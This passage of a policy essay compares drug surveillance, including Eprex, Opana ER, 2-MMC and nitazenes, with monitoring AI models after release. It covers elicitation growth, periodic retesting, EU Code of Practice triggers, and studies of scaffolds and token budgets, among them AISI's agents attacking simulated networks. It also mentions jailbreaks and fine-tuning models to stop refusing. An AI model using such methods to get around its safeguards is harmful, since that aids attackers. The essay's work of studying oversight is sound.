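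In these figures, resistance grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is an estimate of g, the growth limit that any argument from past use requires. Health authorities could also plan their response in advance, and they usually change the recommended drug once resistance passes about 5%. The laboratories tested fresh samples against current drugs, a step with no equivalent in ordinary pharmacovigilance, so the authorities did not have to wait for doctors to report patients who stayed ill.

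### What counts as a new drug

American law has also long recognized that a drug's safety depends on how people use it. A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a "new drug", and the agency's regulations list several ways a drug can be new even when its active ingredient is old (FindLaw, 2025, which matches the official 2011 edition). It may have a new coating or inactive ingredient, or combine existing substances for the first time or in a new proportion. It may also be new because it is used for a different disease, at a new dose, by a new method of administration or for a longer course of treatment.

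Drug law therefore regulates the product together with its use. This weakens Carpenter and Ezell's argument that drug regulation works because everyone can identify the molecule. The polysorbate in Eprex and the hard tablet of Opana ER would both count as new components under this list, though the molecule in each drug stayed the same. If the law can treat an old molecule in a new coating as a new drug, it could presumably treat old weights in a new scaffold as a new product.

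But the provision on dose and method applies only to conditions of use "prescribed, recommended, or suggested in the labeling". A company that wants to sell its tablet for injection needs a new approval. A person who dissolves the same tablet and injects it has not created a new drug in the legal sense, and neither has a doctor who doubles the dose. The rule covers changes that the manufacturer makes or promotes. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer that releases its model with new tools, but not an outsider who writes better tools and posts them online.

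### Chemists who redesign the molecule

In one area of drug policy, makers keep changing the product to escape control. The law traditionally bans drugs by naming them, so a chemist can slightly alter a banned molecule, keep much of its effect and sell the result as legal until a government adds it to the list of banned drugs. EU law calls such products new psychoactive substances and defines them as drugs that the United Nations conventions do not control but that may pose a comparable threat to public health.

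The EU set up an Early Warning System for new psychoactive substances in 1997. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) runs it with the police agency Europol. EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* describes a network of 29 national systems, covering the EU's members, Norway and Türkiye. Most discoveries begin when police or customs officers seize a powder they do not recognize and a forensic laboratory works out its structure. Other samples come from poisoned patients, autopsies, users and test purchases from online shops. The national system sends the chemical data to EUDA, which checks that the substance is new and formally notifies the whole network. This improves detection, because laboratories in other countries can then add the substance to their routine screening.

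After that, the agency looks for signals of harm much as a drug regulator does. It may put a substance under intensive monitoring, which obliges members of the network to speed up their reports, or issue a public health alert. If the substance might pose risks across the EU, the agency starts a procedure with deadlines set by an EU regulation. It asks the European Medicines Agency, Europol and other bodies what they know, and must finish an initial report within five weeks. The European Commission then has two weeks to request a risk assessment, and the agency's scientific committee has six weeks to carry it out. The assessment must therefore be finished within 13 weeks of the first requests for information, unless the Commission grants an extension. The Commission can then propose to control the substance throughout the EU.

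The stimulant 2-MMC is an example of this. The dates come from EUDA's initial report (EUDA, 2025) and its *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 2-MMC appears on the European market |
| May 2014 | The agency formally notifies the network |
| October 2015 | China bans 2-MMC, and supply to Europe declines |
| October 2021 | The Netherlands bans a close relative, 3-MMC |
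| 2022 | Large imports of 2-MMC from India begin |
| July 2024 | The agency puts 2-MMC under intensive monitoring |
| February 2025 | The agency begins its initial report |
| May 2025 | The scientific committee assesses the risks |
| January 2026 | EU controls enter into force |
| July 2026 | Deadline for member states to change their laws |

The scientific work took about three months, as the law requires, but more than two years passed between the start of the imports and the initial report, and about eight more months between the risk assessment and the EU's controls. In the meantime, three countries had reported 40 poisonings with suspected or probable exposure to 2-MMC, and five had reported eight deaths with confirmed exposure. All eight people had also taken other substances, so nobody knows what part 2-MMC played. The delay also mattered less than it might seem, because 21 of the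 27 member states already restricted the drug under their own laws by the time of the initial report.

Early reports of 2-MMC gave no sign of the increase that followed. From 2018 to 2021, police and customs across Europe reported nine cases of 2-MMC powder, totalling 39 grams. In 2024 they reported more than 33 tonnes. An official in 2021 who treated those 39 grams as a single year's supply and assumed tenfold growth every year would have forecast 39 kilograms for 2024, about 850 times too low. The molecule stayed the same, but demand for it changed after the Dutch ban on 3-MMC, and so did the source of supply.

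Not every laboratory can tell 2-MMC from 3-MMC, because their molecules contain the same atoms in slightly different positions. Drug-checking services analyzed samples that users had brought in and found that dealers had mainly sold 2-MMC as 3-MMC, so a user who reported a bad reaction would often have named the wrong drug.

EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) says the agency was monitoring 1,050 substances at the end of 2025, 50 of them new that year. It had identified 47 new substances in 2024, according to EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System monitors 1000 NPS*. Only about 400 of the older substances appeared on the market that year, and five substances made up almost 90% of the weight that law enforcement reported.

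New drugs tend to follow each new control. Since 2019, a family of opioids called nitazenes has largely replaced variants of fentanyl in Europe. Countries detected 380 nitazene tablets in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. China banned nitazenes as a group in July 2025, and EUDA expects that another family, the orphines, may take their place. At least three orphines had reached Europe before the ban. EUDA formally notified one of them, spirochlorphine, in April 2025, but police and customs had already seized 5.6 kilograms of material in 2024 that turned out to contain it. Five countries have reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

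Yet EUDA credits controls with helping to reduce the number of new substances that appear each year, particularly in the groups that governments targeted. Some of these laws cover a whole family of molecules, so a chemist cannot evade them by changing one atom. After China introduced such a law for synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, supply to Europe fell and the most common compounds became much scarcer. There are now signs that producers have moved some manufacturing to Europe. In 2025, EUDA also launched the European Drug Alert System, a faster channel for acute dangers.

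This precedent fits AI better than ordinary pharmacovigilance does. The producers are adversaries who study the rules and share methods, and the system is designed on the assumption that they will keep inventing new substances. It still detects most of the substances that reach the market in quantity, and it pools reports by chemical structure even when dealers use the wrong name.

### How far the precedents carry over

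In each of these cases, the risk changed after approval or the drug was never approved, and surveillance still found something officials could act on. This refutes the simplest version of the opposing argument, that surveillance is useless unless the product stays the same. The cases do not settle whether surveillance would work at the pace of AI, which depends on how fast and how far each change could go and on what it took for another person to repeat it.

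| Change | Size or speed | What another person needs to repeat it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-label prescribing | 44% more adverse events | A doctor and the drug | How bodies respond to the drug |
| Sorivudine with fluorouracil | Up to 5 times the exposure | Both drugs | The share of clearance that DPD provides |
| Reformulated Eprex | Up to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years, against 0.2 | A dose of the changed product | One manufacturer's output |
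| Injecting Opana ER | Up to 10 times as much drug in the blood | A tablet and a syringe | Absorption cannot exceed 100% |
| Resistant gonorrhea | 1.6 times as common each year | An infection | Contact between people |
| Synthetic cathinones, the family that includes 2-MMC | 0.7 tonnes in 2020, 48.5 tonnes in 2024 | A fresh supply of the chemical | Factories and shipping |

Biology limits how much more of the drug users can get from the medicines in the table. Injecting oxymorphone puts all of it in the blood, so no other method can deliver more from the same tablet. A pharmacologist who knew that swallowing the tablet delivers a tenth of the dose could have calculated, before it went on sale, that injecting it would deliver ten times as much. Nobody has a comparable figure for a model that fails at a task today. A new scaffold might double its success rate or raise it a hundredfold, and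 the only known limit is solving the task every time.

Still, nobody predicted the antibodies in Eprex patients or the clots in Tennessee. Pharmacology limited how much of a drug reached the body more reliably than it limited the drug's effects.

The analogy is weakest on copying. Knowledge of how to inject a tablet or change a molecule spreads as easily as a jailbreak, and it is often public. But each further victim needs another dose, which somebody has to make, move and sell. A person who finds a better way of prompting a model can post it as a few lines of text, and thousands of people can use it the same day on a model they already have. They may still have to pay for inference compute, and some scaffolds take skill to run, but copying the method costs far less than importing 33 tonnes of powder.

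Among drugs, new psychoactive substances come closest to the speed of software, but their growth was uneven. The quantity of synthetic cathinones that authorities reported rose about 2.9-fold a year on average between 2020 and 2024. It rose twelvefold in the first year, from 0.7 to 8.5 tonnes, so a regulator who had set g at the later average would have greatly underestimated that year's growth. Tonnage is also a poor measure of harm, and researchers would have to measure the equivalent growth rate for an AI model.

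Most of the responses were slow by the standards of AI. European authorities acted on Eprex four years after its formula changed, and the FDA took about five years to act on Opana ER. The CDC changed its advice on gonorrhea six years after the low figure of 2001, and the EU controlled 2-MMC about four years after the drug's return. The exception was sorivudine, which its maker stopped selling before the end of 1993. Patients died soon after taking it, and they were already under medical care. AI developers replace their leading models several times in four years, so a method that works on one model may be useless or obsolete by the time a regulator rules on it.

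Harm from drugs is also easier to trace because the person who takes a drug is usually the person it harms. That person goes to a hospital, where a doctor can often identify the drug from a history or a blood sample. When someone uses a model to break into a company's computers, the attacker has every reason to hide the method, and the company may never learn that a model was involved. The drug users in Tennessee also broke the law and hid what they were doing, but they came to doctors' attention because they became ill.

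In most of the successes on the list, supply passed through a chokepoint. One company made Eprex, another made Opana ER, and a few bulk shipments from India accounted for most of the cathinones that reached the EU. China's bans worked for a time because so many of the chemicals came from its factories. The provider of a hosted model is a similar chokepoint, but an open-weight model has none after release.

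## The view that surveillance can be redesigned for a changing product

A third group of researchers and policy writers accept that AI models change faster than drugs and that records of past use become outdated, but they would keep surveillance and change what it covers. Some want data from everyone who handles a model after release, or want developers to repeat their tests as users find better methods. Others would track attack methods or harmful uses instead of models. The European Union has already adopted parts of this approach in its rules for the most capable models.

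### Reports from everyone who handles a model

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with 20 experts to examine how FDA oversight could apply to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It used the FDA's Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, as its example. The report recommended that regulators approve models before sale, but seven of its 16 recommendations concern what happens afterwards. Developers and the companies that build on their models would disclose incidents, including near misses, and professionals such as doctors and teachers might have to do the same. An ombudsman could take complaints from the public. Developers and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to restrict or retire a model found to be harmful.

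The institute also wanted companies to document planned and foreseeable modifications and share those records along the supply chain. That would help a regulator follow a model through several companies' products. It would help less with scaffolds built by outsiders, because nobody in the chain has planned them.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who co-wrote that paper, later worked out which data a government should request. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the data by who holds it. Companies that host models know how much people use them and in which industries. Companies that build applications know what people use them for and how often the model calls outside tools. Outside observation usually reveals incidents and wider effects on society. The paper mainly argues that governments should link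 all of this data so that they can trace a harm to a kind of use and choose a remedy that fits.

Their list includes the total volume of use, which drug-report databases lack, and misuse statistics, such as refused requests and closed accounts. Together with incident reports, these could help separate the two factors of the hazard rate, the share of uses that are attempts at misuse (a) and the chance that an attempt succeeds (q). Suppose a model has the same number of uses in January and July, and its provider detects 1,000 attempts at fraud in each month, but banks trace 30 frauds to the model in January and 120 in July. The share of attempts has apparently stayed the same, so their chance of success has probably quadrupled.

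But the figures would be the same if attempts had become four times as common and a new jailbreak had cut the provider's detection rate to a quarter of its former level. Stein and colleagues add that a duty to report misuse gives companies a reason to look for it less carefully, and that the details in those reports can help attackers. They also acknowledge the gap in surveillance of open-weight models run on private hardware, though a cloud company that hosts such a model still receives data about its use.

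*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the drug system in its proposal for AI in health care. Anyone in contact with an AI system, including patients, nurses and the system's operators, could report a harm. The report would give the system's version, the hardware and software around it, how staff had processed the data and what happened before the error. An analyst could use this information to keep two models' cases separate even if the models share a name.

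They also suggest an equivalent of how doctors investigate a suspected drug reaction. A doctor can stop the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, and sometimes restarts the drug to see whether the reaction returns. A developer could try to reproduce the error and then remove or replace parts of the system one at a time. This should be easier with software than with a patient, as long as the version that failed still exists. Developers would also update their safety findings periodically, as drug companies do.

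However, Balendran and colleagues note that regulators mainly approve "locked" medical AI systems, which stay the same after approval. The researchers are mostly concerned with changes in a system's surroundings, such as a hospital with different patients or scanners. The errors they discuss are accidental, and the people who see these errors generally want them fixed.

Bommasani and colleagues favor combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. An agency would define a reportable event by the harm it caused, so a report could reveal a danger that no one had thought to test for, whether it came from a new version, a scaffold or a jailbreak. They would also start with a small, tightly defined set of harms to keep the reports consistent, and widen it after reviewing those reports. Catching unexpected dangers and keeping reports consistent conflict to some extent,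 because a narrow definition is more likely to exclude the unexpected case.

| Proposal | What it would collect | From whom | How it might reveal that people can do more with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Incidents, near misses, complaints, foreseeable modifications | Developers, companies that build on their models, professionals, the public | A modification appears in a company's documents |
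| Stein and colleagues | Volume of use, tool use, misuse statistics, incidents | Hosts, application companies, outside observers | Harm rises faster than use, or tool use increases |
| Balendran and colleagues | Case reports with version details, repeated evaluations | Patients, clinicians, hospitals, developers | Errors differ between versions or settings |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Events that meet a definition of harm | Developers (mandatory), users (voluntary) | A new kind of harm appears |

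Most of these data are useful only if someone notices a harm and reports it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that even mandatory reporting systems can have low compliance, and say that reporting may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in reducing. A nurse whose software misreads scans has that interest, unlike a person who uses a model to steal money.

### Rerunning the tests

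Incident reports cannot show that people can do more harm with a model until somebody has done it, or nearly done it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay by Joshua Clymer from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to find out earlier. Clymer says that a capability test should produce an upper bound, a score that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular setting. Testers choose the measure, such as the number of successful break-ins, and build a harmless task that resembles the real one. They then get the best performance they can from the model and estimate what that performance implies for the real task.

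When the danger is misuse, the testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so the bound holds only if the testers are at least as capable as those people. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists likely to use the model.

That comparison is fairly simple while everything stays fixed, but researchers will keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. Clymer doubts that any developer can assemble a team to represent "the entirety of the ML [machine learning] research community."

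His solution is to treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones. The developer tests the model under conditions that cautiously approximate today's, relies on the result for a limited time, and then tests again with whatever methods have appeared since. The contractors can read the research community's papers, as lone terrorists can, so they should keep their advantage over the terrorists without having to invent everything themselves. The monthly laboratory tests for resistant gonorrhea worked similarly.

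Clymer adds the condition that the model must stay secure on the developer's servers. If the weights are public or stolen, the developer can still rerun the test but cannot change other people's copies. Clymer's example of a model that could become much more dangerous over time has open weights.

The argument also depends on attackers mostly using published methods. That is plausible for lone terrorists but less so for an intelligence agency or a large criminal group, which could develop its own scaffolds and keep them secret. Even when a method is published, attackers can use it before the next test.

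A safety margin can cover that time if someone can say how fast the methods improve. Suppose a 50% success rate on some test task would be unacceptable, and the developer tests every six months and needs a month to respond to a bad result. Up to seven months can then pass between the last reassuring test and the response. If better methods can at most double the success rate in six months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(7/6), or about 2.2, in seven. The developer therefore has to act on any result above 22%. The table gives the corresponding limits for monthly tests and for faster growth.

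| Largest possible growth in six months | Limit with a test every six months | Limit with a test every month |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 22% | 40% |
| Tenfold | 3% | 23% |

If the testers also get only half the performance that the best attackers could get, all four limits fall by half. Frequent testing helps most when methods improve quickly, since a developer that tests twice a year would then have to treat almost any success as a warning. But the limits are only as accurate as the assumed growth rate, so Clymer's method also needs an estimate of g, the growth limit on which the value of past evidence depends. Retesting helps because the estimate has to cover only a few months and each test provides a new measurement.

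### Recording attacks instead of models

Computer security already has a system for products that stay the same while attackers learn more about them. In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed a serious flaw that had been in Log4j, a widely used logging program, since 2013. A company running an old copy had the same software before and after the disclosure, but its risk was far greater once attackers everywhere knew what to try.

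Security specialists therefore keep records by flaw. A public catalogue gives each flaw a number, and its entries list the affected programs and versions. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later, which gives the maker time to prepare a fix.

Bommasani and colleagues want similar channels for AI. They point out that people can often reuse a jailbreak for one language model on many others, including models from different developers. A report that reaches only one developer leaves the others exposed. Carpenter and Ezell raised the problem of working out which other systems a report applies to. Organizing records by method would also ease this problem, because each developer could try the reported method on its own model.

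Outsiders who look for such flaws take a legal risk, since many AI companies' terms of service prohibit the research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise that companies would not punish good-faith evaluators. Security researchers already have similar protections.

The comparison fits jailbreaks better than elicitation. After a jailbreak, a developer can try to repair the safeguard. A scaffold that makes a model better at programming is a useful product, and its author has no reason to report it as a flaw. The developer may even be selling one. The developer also has nothing to repair, because the model is working as intended. Still, developers could use a catalogue of published elicitation methods to know when to rerun their tests, as Clymer's approach requires.

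The comparison with software fixes fails for open-weight models at the installation step. People who run ordinary software usually have good reason to install a fix, because they are the ones at risk. The person running an open-weight model may be an attacker, who doesn't have that reason to install a safer version.

### Watching what people do with the output

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property* that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, because whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to a harmful web page. A person can ask a model to write the message without showing it the page, and a model that refused to write any such email would have to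 refuse many normal ones.

Surveillance would then measure attacks where they reach their targets. An email company can count the phishing messages its filters catch and those its customers report, whichever model wrote them. Those counts stay comparable when criminals switch models or scaffolds, so the company avoids the problem of pooling reports about a changing product.

This approach has drawbacks. If phishing doubles, the email company's figures do not show whether the cause was a new model, a better scaffold or more criminals, so they give an AI developer little guidance on what to change. Like other surveillance, the approach also works only if attacks are visible and the first losses are tolerable, which is realistic for email but perhaps not for biological weapons. And some requests, such as one for detailed help in making a nerve agent, are cause for concern even without much context,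 and the company that runs the model may be the first to know about them.

### When EU rules require a new assessment

The EU combines several of these ideas in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces developers' duties under the Act from August 2, 2026, with fines if necessary. Developers have another year to comply for models already on the EU market before August 2025.

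Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Measure 7.6, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. It gives these examples:

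- One of the conditions that the developer listed has occurred.
- The model's capabilities have changed materially or will do so, for instance through more training, new tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been part of a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

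Under this wording, a scaffold built by an outsider can trigger a new assessment even if the developer has not changed the model. American drug law has no equivalent trigger when patients find new ways to take a tablet.

If developers plan a change that triggers an update, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, they need only update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. They must also send an updated report for their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this report if the model's capabilities have not changed, they will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed.

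The exception for unchanged capabilities is hard to apply to elicitation. A developer that has not rerun its tests may have no good way of knowing whether better methods have increased what the model can do, though the Code requires lighter tests between full assessments, at points the developer defines by time, inference compute or other measures, and these might detect an increase. The six-month rule also stops applying to a model once it is no longer among its developer's most capable, although people may still be using it and writing better scaffolds for it. An update then depends on the developer noticing one of the triggers.

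The Code also requires developers to monitor their models after release, and its examples include several of the methods above. Developers can offer rewards to people who find flaws, support public rankings of models, or search software repositories, malware and online forums for signs of how people use a model. They must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that the 350 signatories wanted, but they cover only evaluators the developer has accepted.

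The Code defines this monitoring as ending when the developer stops offering the model. That makes sense for a hosted model but not for an open-weight one, which people can keep using and improving.

The European Commission's Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the test, and for the possibility that testers failed to get the model's best performance or that users get around the safeguards. These are the right things to allow for, but the Code does not give a size for the margin, requiring only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". In the example above, one developer could assume twofold growth and another tenfold, and their limits would differ by a factor of more than six.

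### What companies have promised

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Some of the criteria concern changes after a test:

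| Criterion | Highest scores | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| States how often to test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Accounts for improvements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Tracks outside changes in risk, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |
| Has a process for finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | 9 of 12 |

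Anthropic was the only company to set its schedule by both elapsed time and growth in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft came closest to Clymer's proposal by committing to retest models at least every six months to see what better fine-tuning and tools had added. Anthropic said it would consider widely available enhancements when judging what a model could do. This brings its tests closer to what users can achieve today but does not by itself account for future methods.

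OpenAI scored 90% for its account of how it tries to get the best performance from a model during a test, while five companies scored zero on the same criterion. A company that tests often but does this poorly will keep finding fewer capabilities than attackers can, so commitments to test often and to draw out a model's best performance are worth much more together.

The scores measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. They also involve judgment, and SaferAI, which produced them, had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third of the 12 companies. Even so, it is hard to see how an outsider could rely on periodic retesting by companies that do not say when they will retest. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later revisions without a clear explanation, so a company may drop a promise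 to test every six months while its model is still in use.

### One-third of the original training

The EU's Code binds the original developer, but other people can change a model too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. The rule applies only to outsiders. According to the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), later training by the original developer always counts as part of the same model's life, however much there is.

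For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Tom Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that enhancements after training usually take less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, or under 10²³ operations here. Somebody could apply 33 enhancements of that size, one after another, and still be just below the threshold. A new scaffold would not count toward the threshold because it involves no training.

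The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold so that most companies could adapt models without taking on the duties of a provider. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters is a good example of why. Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the modification and its training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will still assess each case individually.

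The rule is a reasonable way to assign paperwork, but it would be a poor way to detect new dangers. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, or to get much better at finding security flaws, will normally stay far below the one-third threshold. If the original developer learns of the change, the Code may require it to update its own report. But the guidelines do not make the person who made the change a provider, so nobody has to tell the developer or the AI Office about it.

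## How much more a released model can be made to do

Much of the disagreement is about g, the most the chance of successful misuse can grow from one period to the next.

Researchers have measured how much a better scaffold, more inference compute or some fine-tuning adds to a model's performance. Most of them compared methods that already existed, which shows how much a weak test can underestimate a model. Measuring g requires testing an old model with methods invented after its release, which few people have done.

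### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on techniques that improve a model after its initial training and sorted the techniques into five types. The table gives an example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each use |
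|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some tests, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step before it answers | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
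| Choosing among solutions | A fine-tuned model rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

The techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues needed a common unit to compare them. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score on a test when it uses a technique, and a model without it would have to be trained with C′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

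For example, Toolformer started from a small model trained with about 1.5 × 10²² operations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than 20 times as much training computing. On question answering, it beat a model trained with only 7 times as much computing. It did not improve significantly at translation, although one of its tools was a translation system.

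Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20.

A large compute-equivalent gain can come with only a small increase in the success rate. One technique in the survey, a better way to train the model that rates candidate answers, raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 8 percentage points, from 52% to about 60%. Using about 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20 points, so Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at 200^(8/20), or about 8. But the chance of a correct answer grew by a factor of only 1.15. For AlphaCode, a programming model, a set of enhancements with a compute-equivalent gain of about 6 raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, a factor of 1.8. The value of past evidence depends on the factor by which the success rate grows, and the compute-equivalent gain predicts that factor poorly.

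The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a technique may choose tests that suit it. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and voting on a set of hard mathematics problems, and they considered some of its results implausibly high. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in more recent models.

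Developers have since moved some of these techniques into training. The reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in late 2024 write out a chain of thought by default, so pre-release tests now include the gain from doing so, which users of earlier models had to discover for themselves.

### The same model in three scaffolds

Newer studies compare scaffolds directly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose tasks call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan and then start afresh to carry it out. Each model attempted every question three times in each scaffold.

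The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the 86 harder questions. It answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

The 28-point gap excludes runs that hit an error in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished, mostly because of this error, and on the harder questions about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two more structured scaffolds failed. The error occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page, so the missing runs may not be a random sample, and the true gap could be anywhere between 14 and 28 points.

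The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser where the others had a search function, and it had no text editor. In Starace's statistical model, which covers both levels of difficulty, Opus's odds of success were 3.3 and 3.6 times as high with the two structured scaffolds as with ReAct. The structured scaffolds had the same tools and performed about equally well, so better tools may explain much of the gap. Starace also left reasoning mode off for every model to save money, which few people would do if they wanted a model's best work.

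Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding the runs that hit the connection error.

| Model | Gap on easier questions (points) | Gap on harder questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
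| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among Anthropic's models, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, the prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. GPT-5.5's performance hardly depended on the scaffold at either level of difficulty. A tester therefore cannot assume that a strong model will show its full ability in whatever scaffold is available, although 28 points is the extreme case.

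METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, found no difference in a similar comparison. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. Its researcher resampled the results to see how much they might vary by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, while GPT-5 did better in Codex than in the METR scaffold it was compared with in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 32 million tokens instead of 8 million barely changed its time horizon in Claude Code. METR's tasks allowed no human input, so the products may do better in ordinary use, where people usually check in on the work.

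Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked at a wider set of results, covering 18 models on public benchmarks. In some cases, moving a model from a general scaffold to a specialized one achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 100 times as many attempts. But on GAIA, one change of scaffold made some models better and cheaper and others worse. The researchers also write that they have too little data over time to say how much scaffolds have improved, which an estimate of g would need.

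A scaffold that makes a model more capable does not necessarily weaken its safeguards. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran about 60,000 tests on six models. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, apparently because it dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. These tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, so they show little about whether a scaffold makes a model more willing to help with a crime.

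### From 10 million tokens to 100 million

A user can also keep the same scaffold and pay for more inference compute. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much this helps with hacking in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attacked two simulated targets, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break and an industrial control system that takes seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens required no special skill from the operator and increased progress by up to 59%, with no observed plateau.

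Newer models made a bigger difference than larger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The simulated networks were easier than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the attacker started with a foothold inside.

AISI found a similar effect on shorter hacking problems in work with Irregular, a company that also evaluates AI models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Older models gained less from a bigger budget because they tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. AISI dates the change to models released from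 about November 2025.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why tests with small token budgets can understate what a model can do. On both hacking and programming tasks, the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need. A task that takes a person a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, and an hour's task takes millions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon for hacking grew about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI measured the time horizon here as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's.

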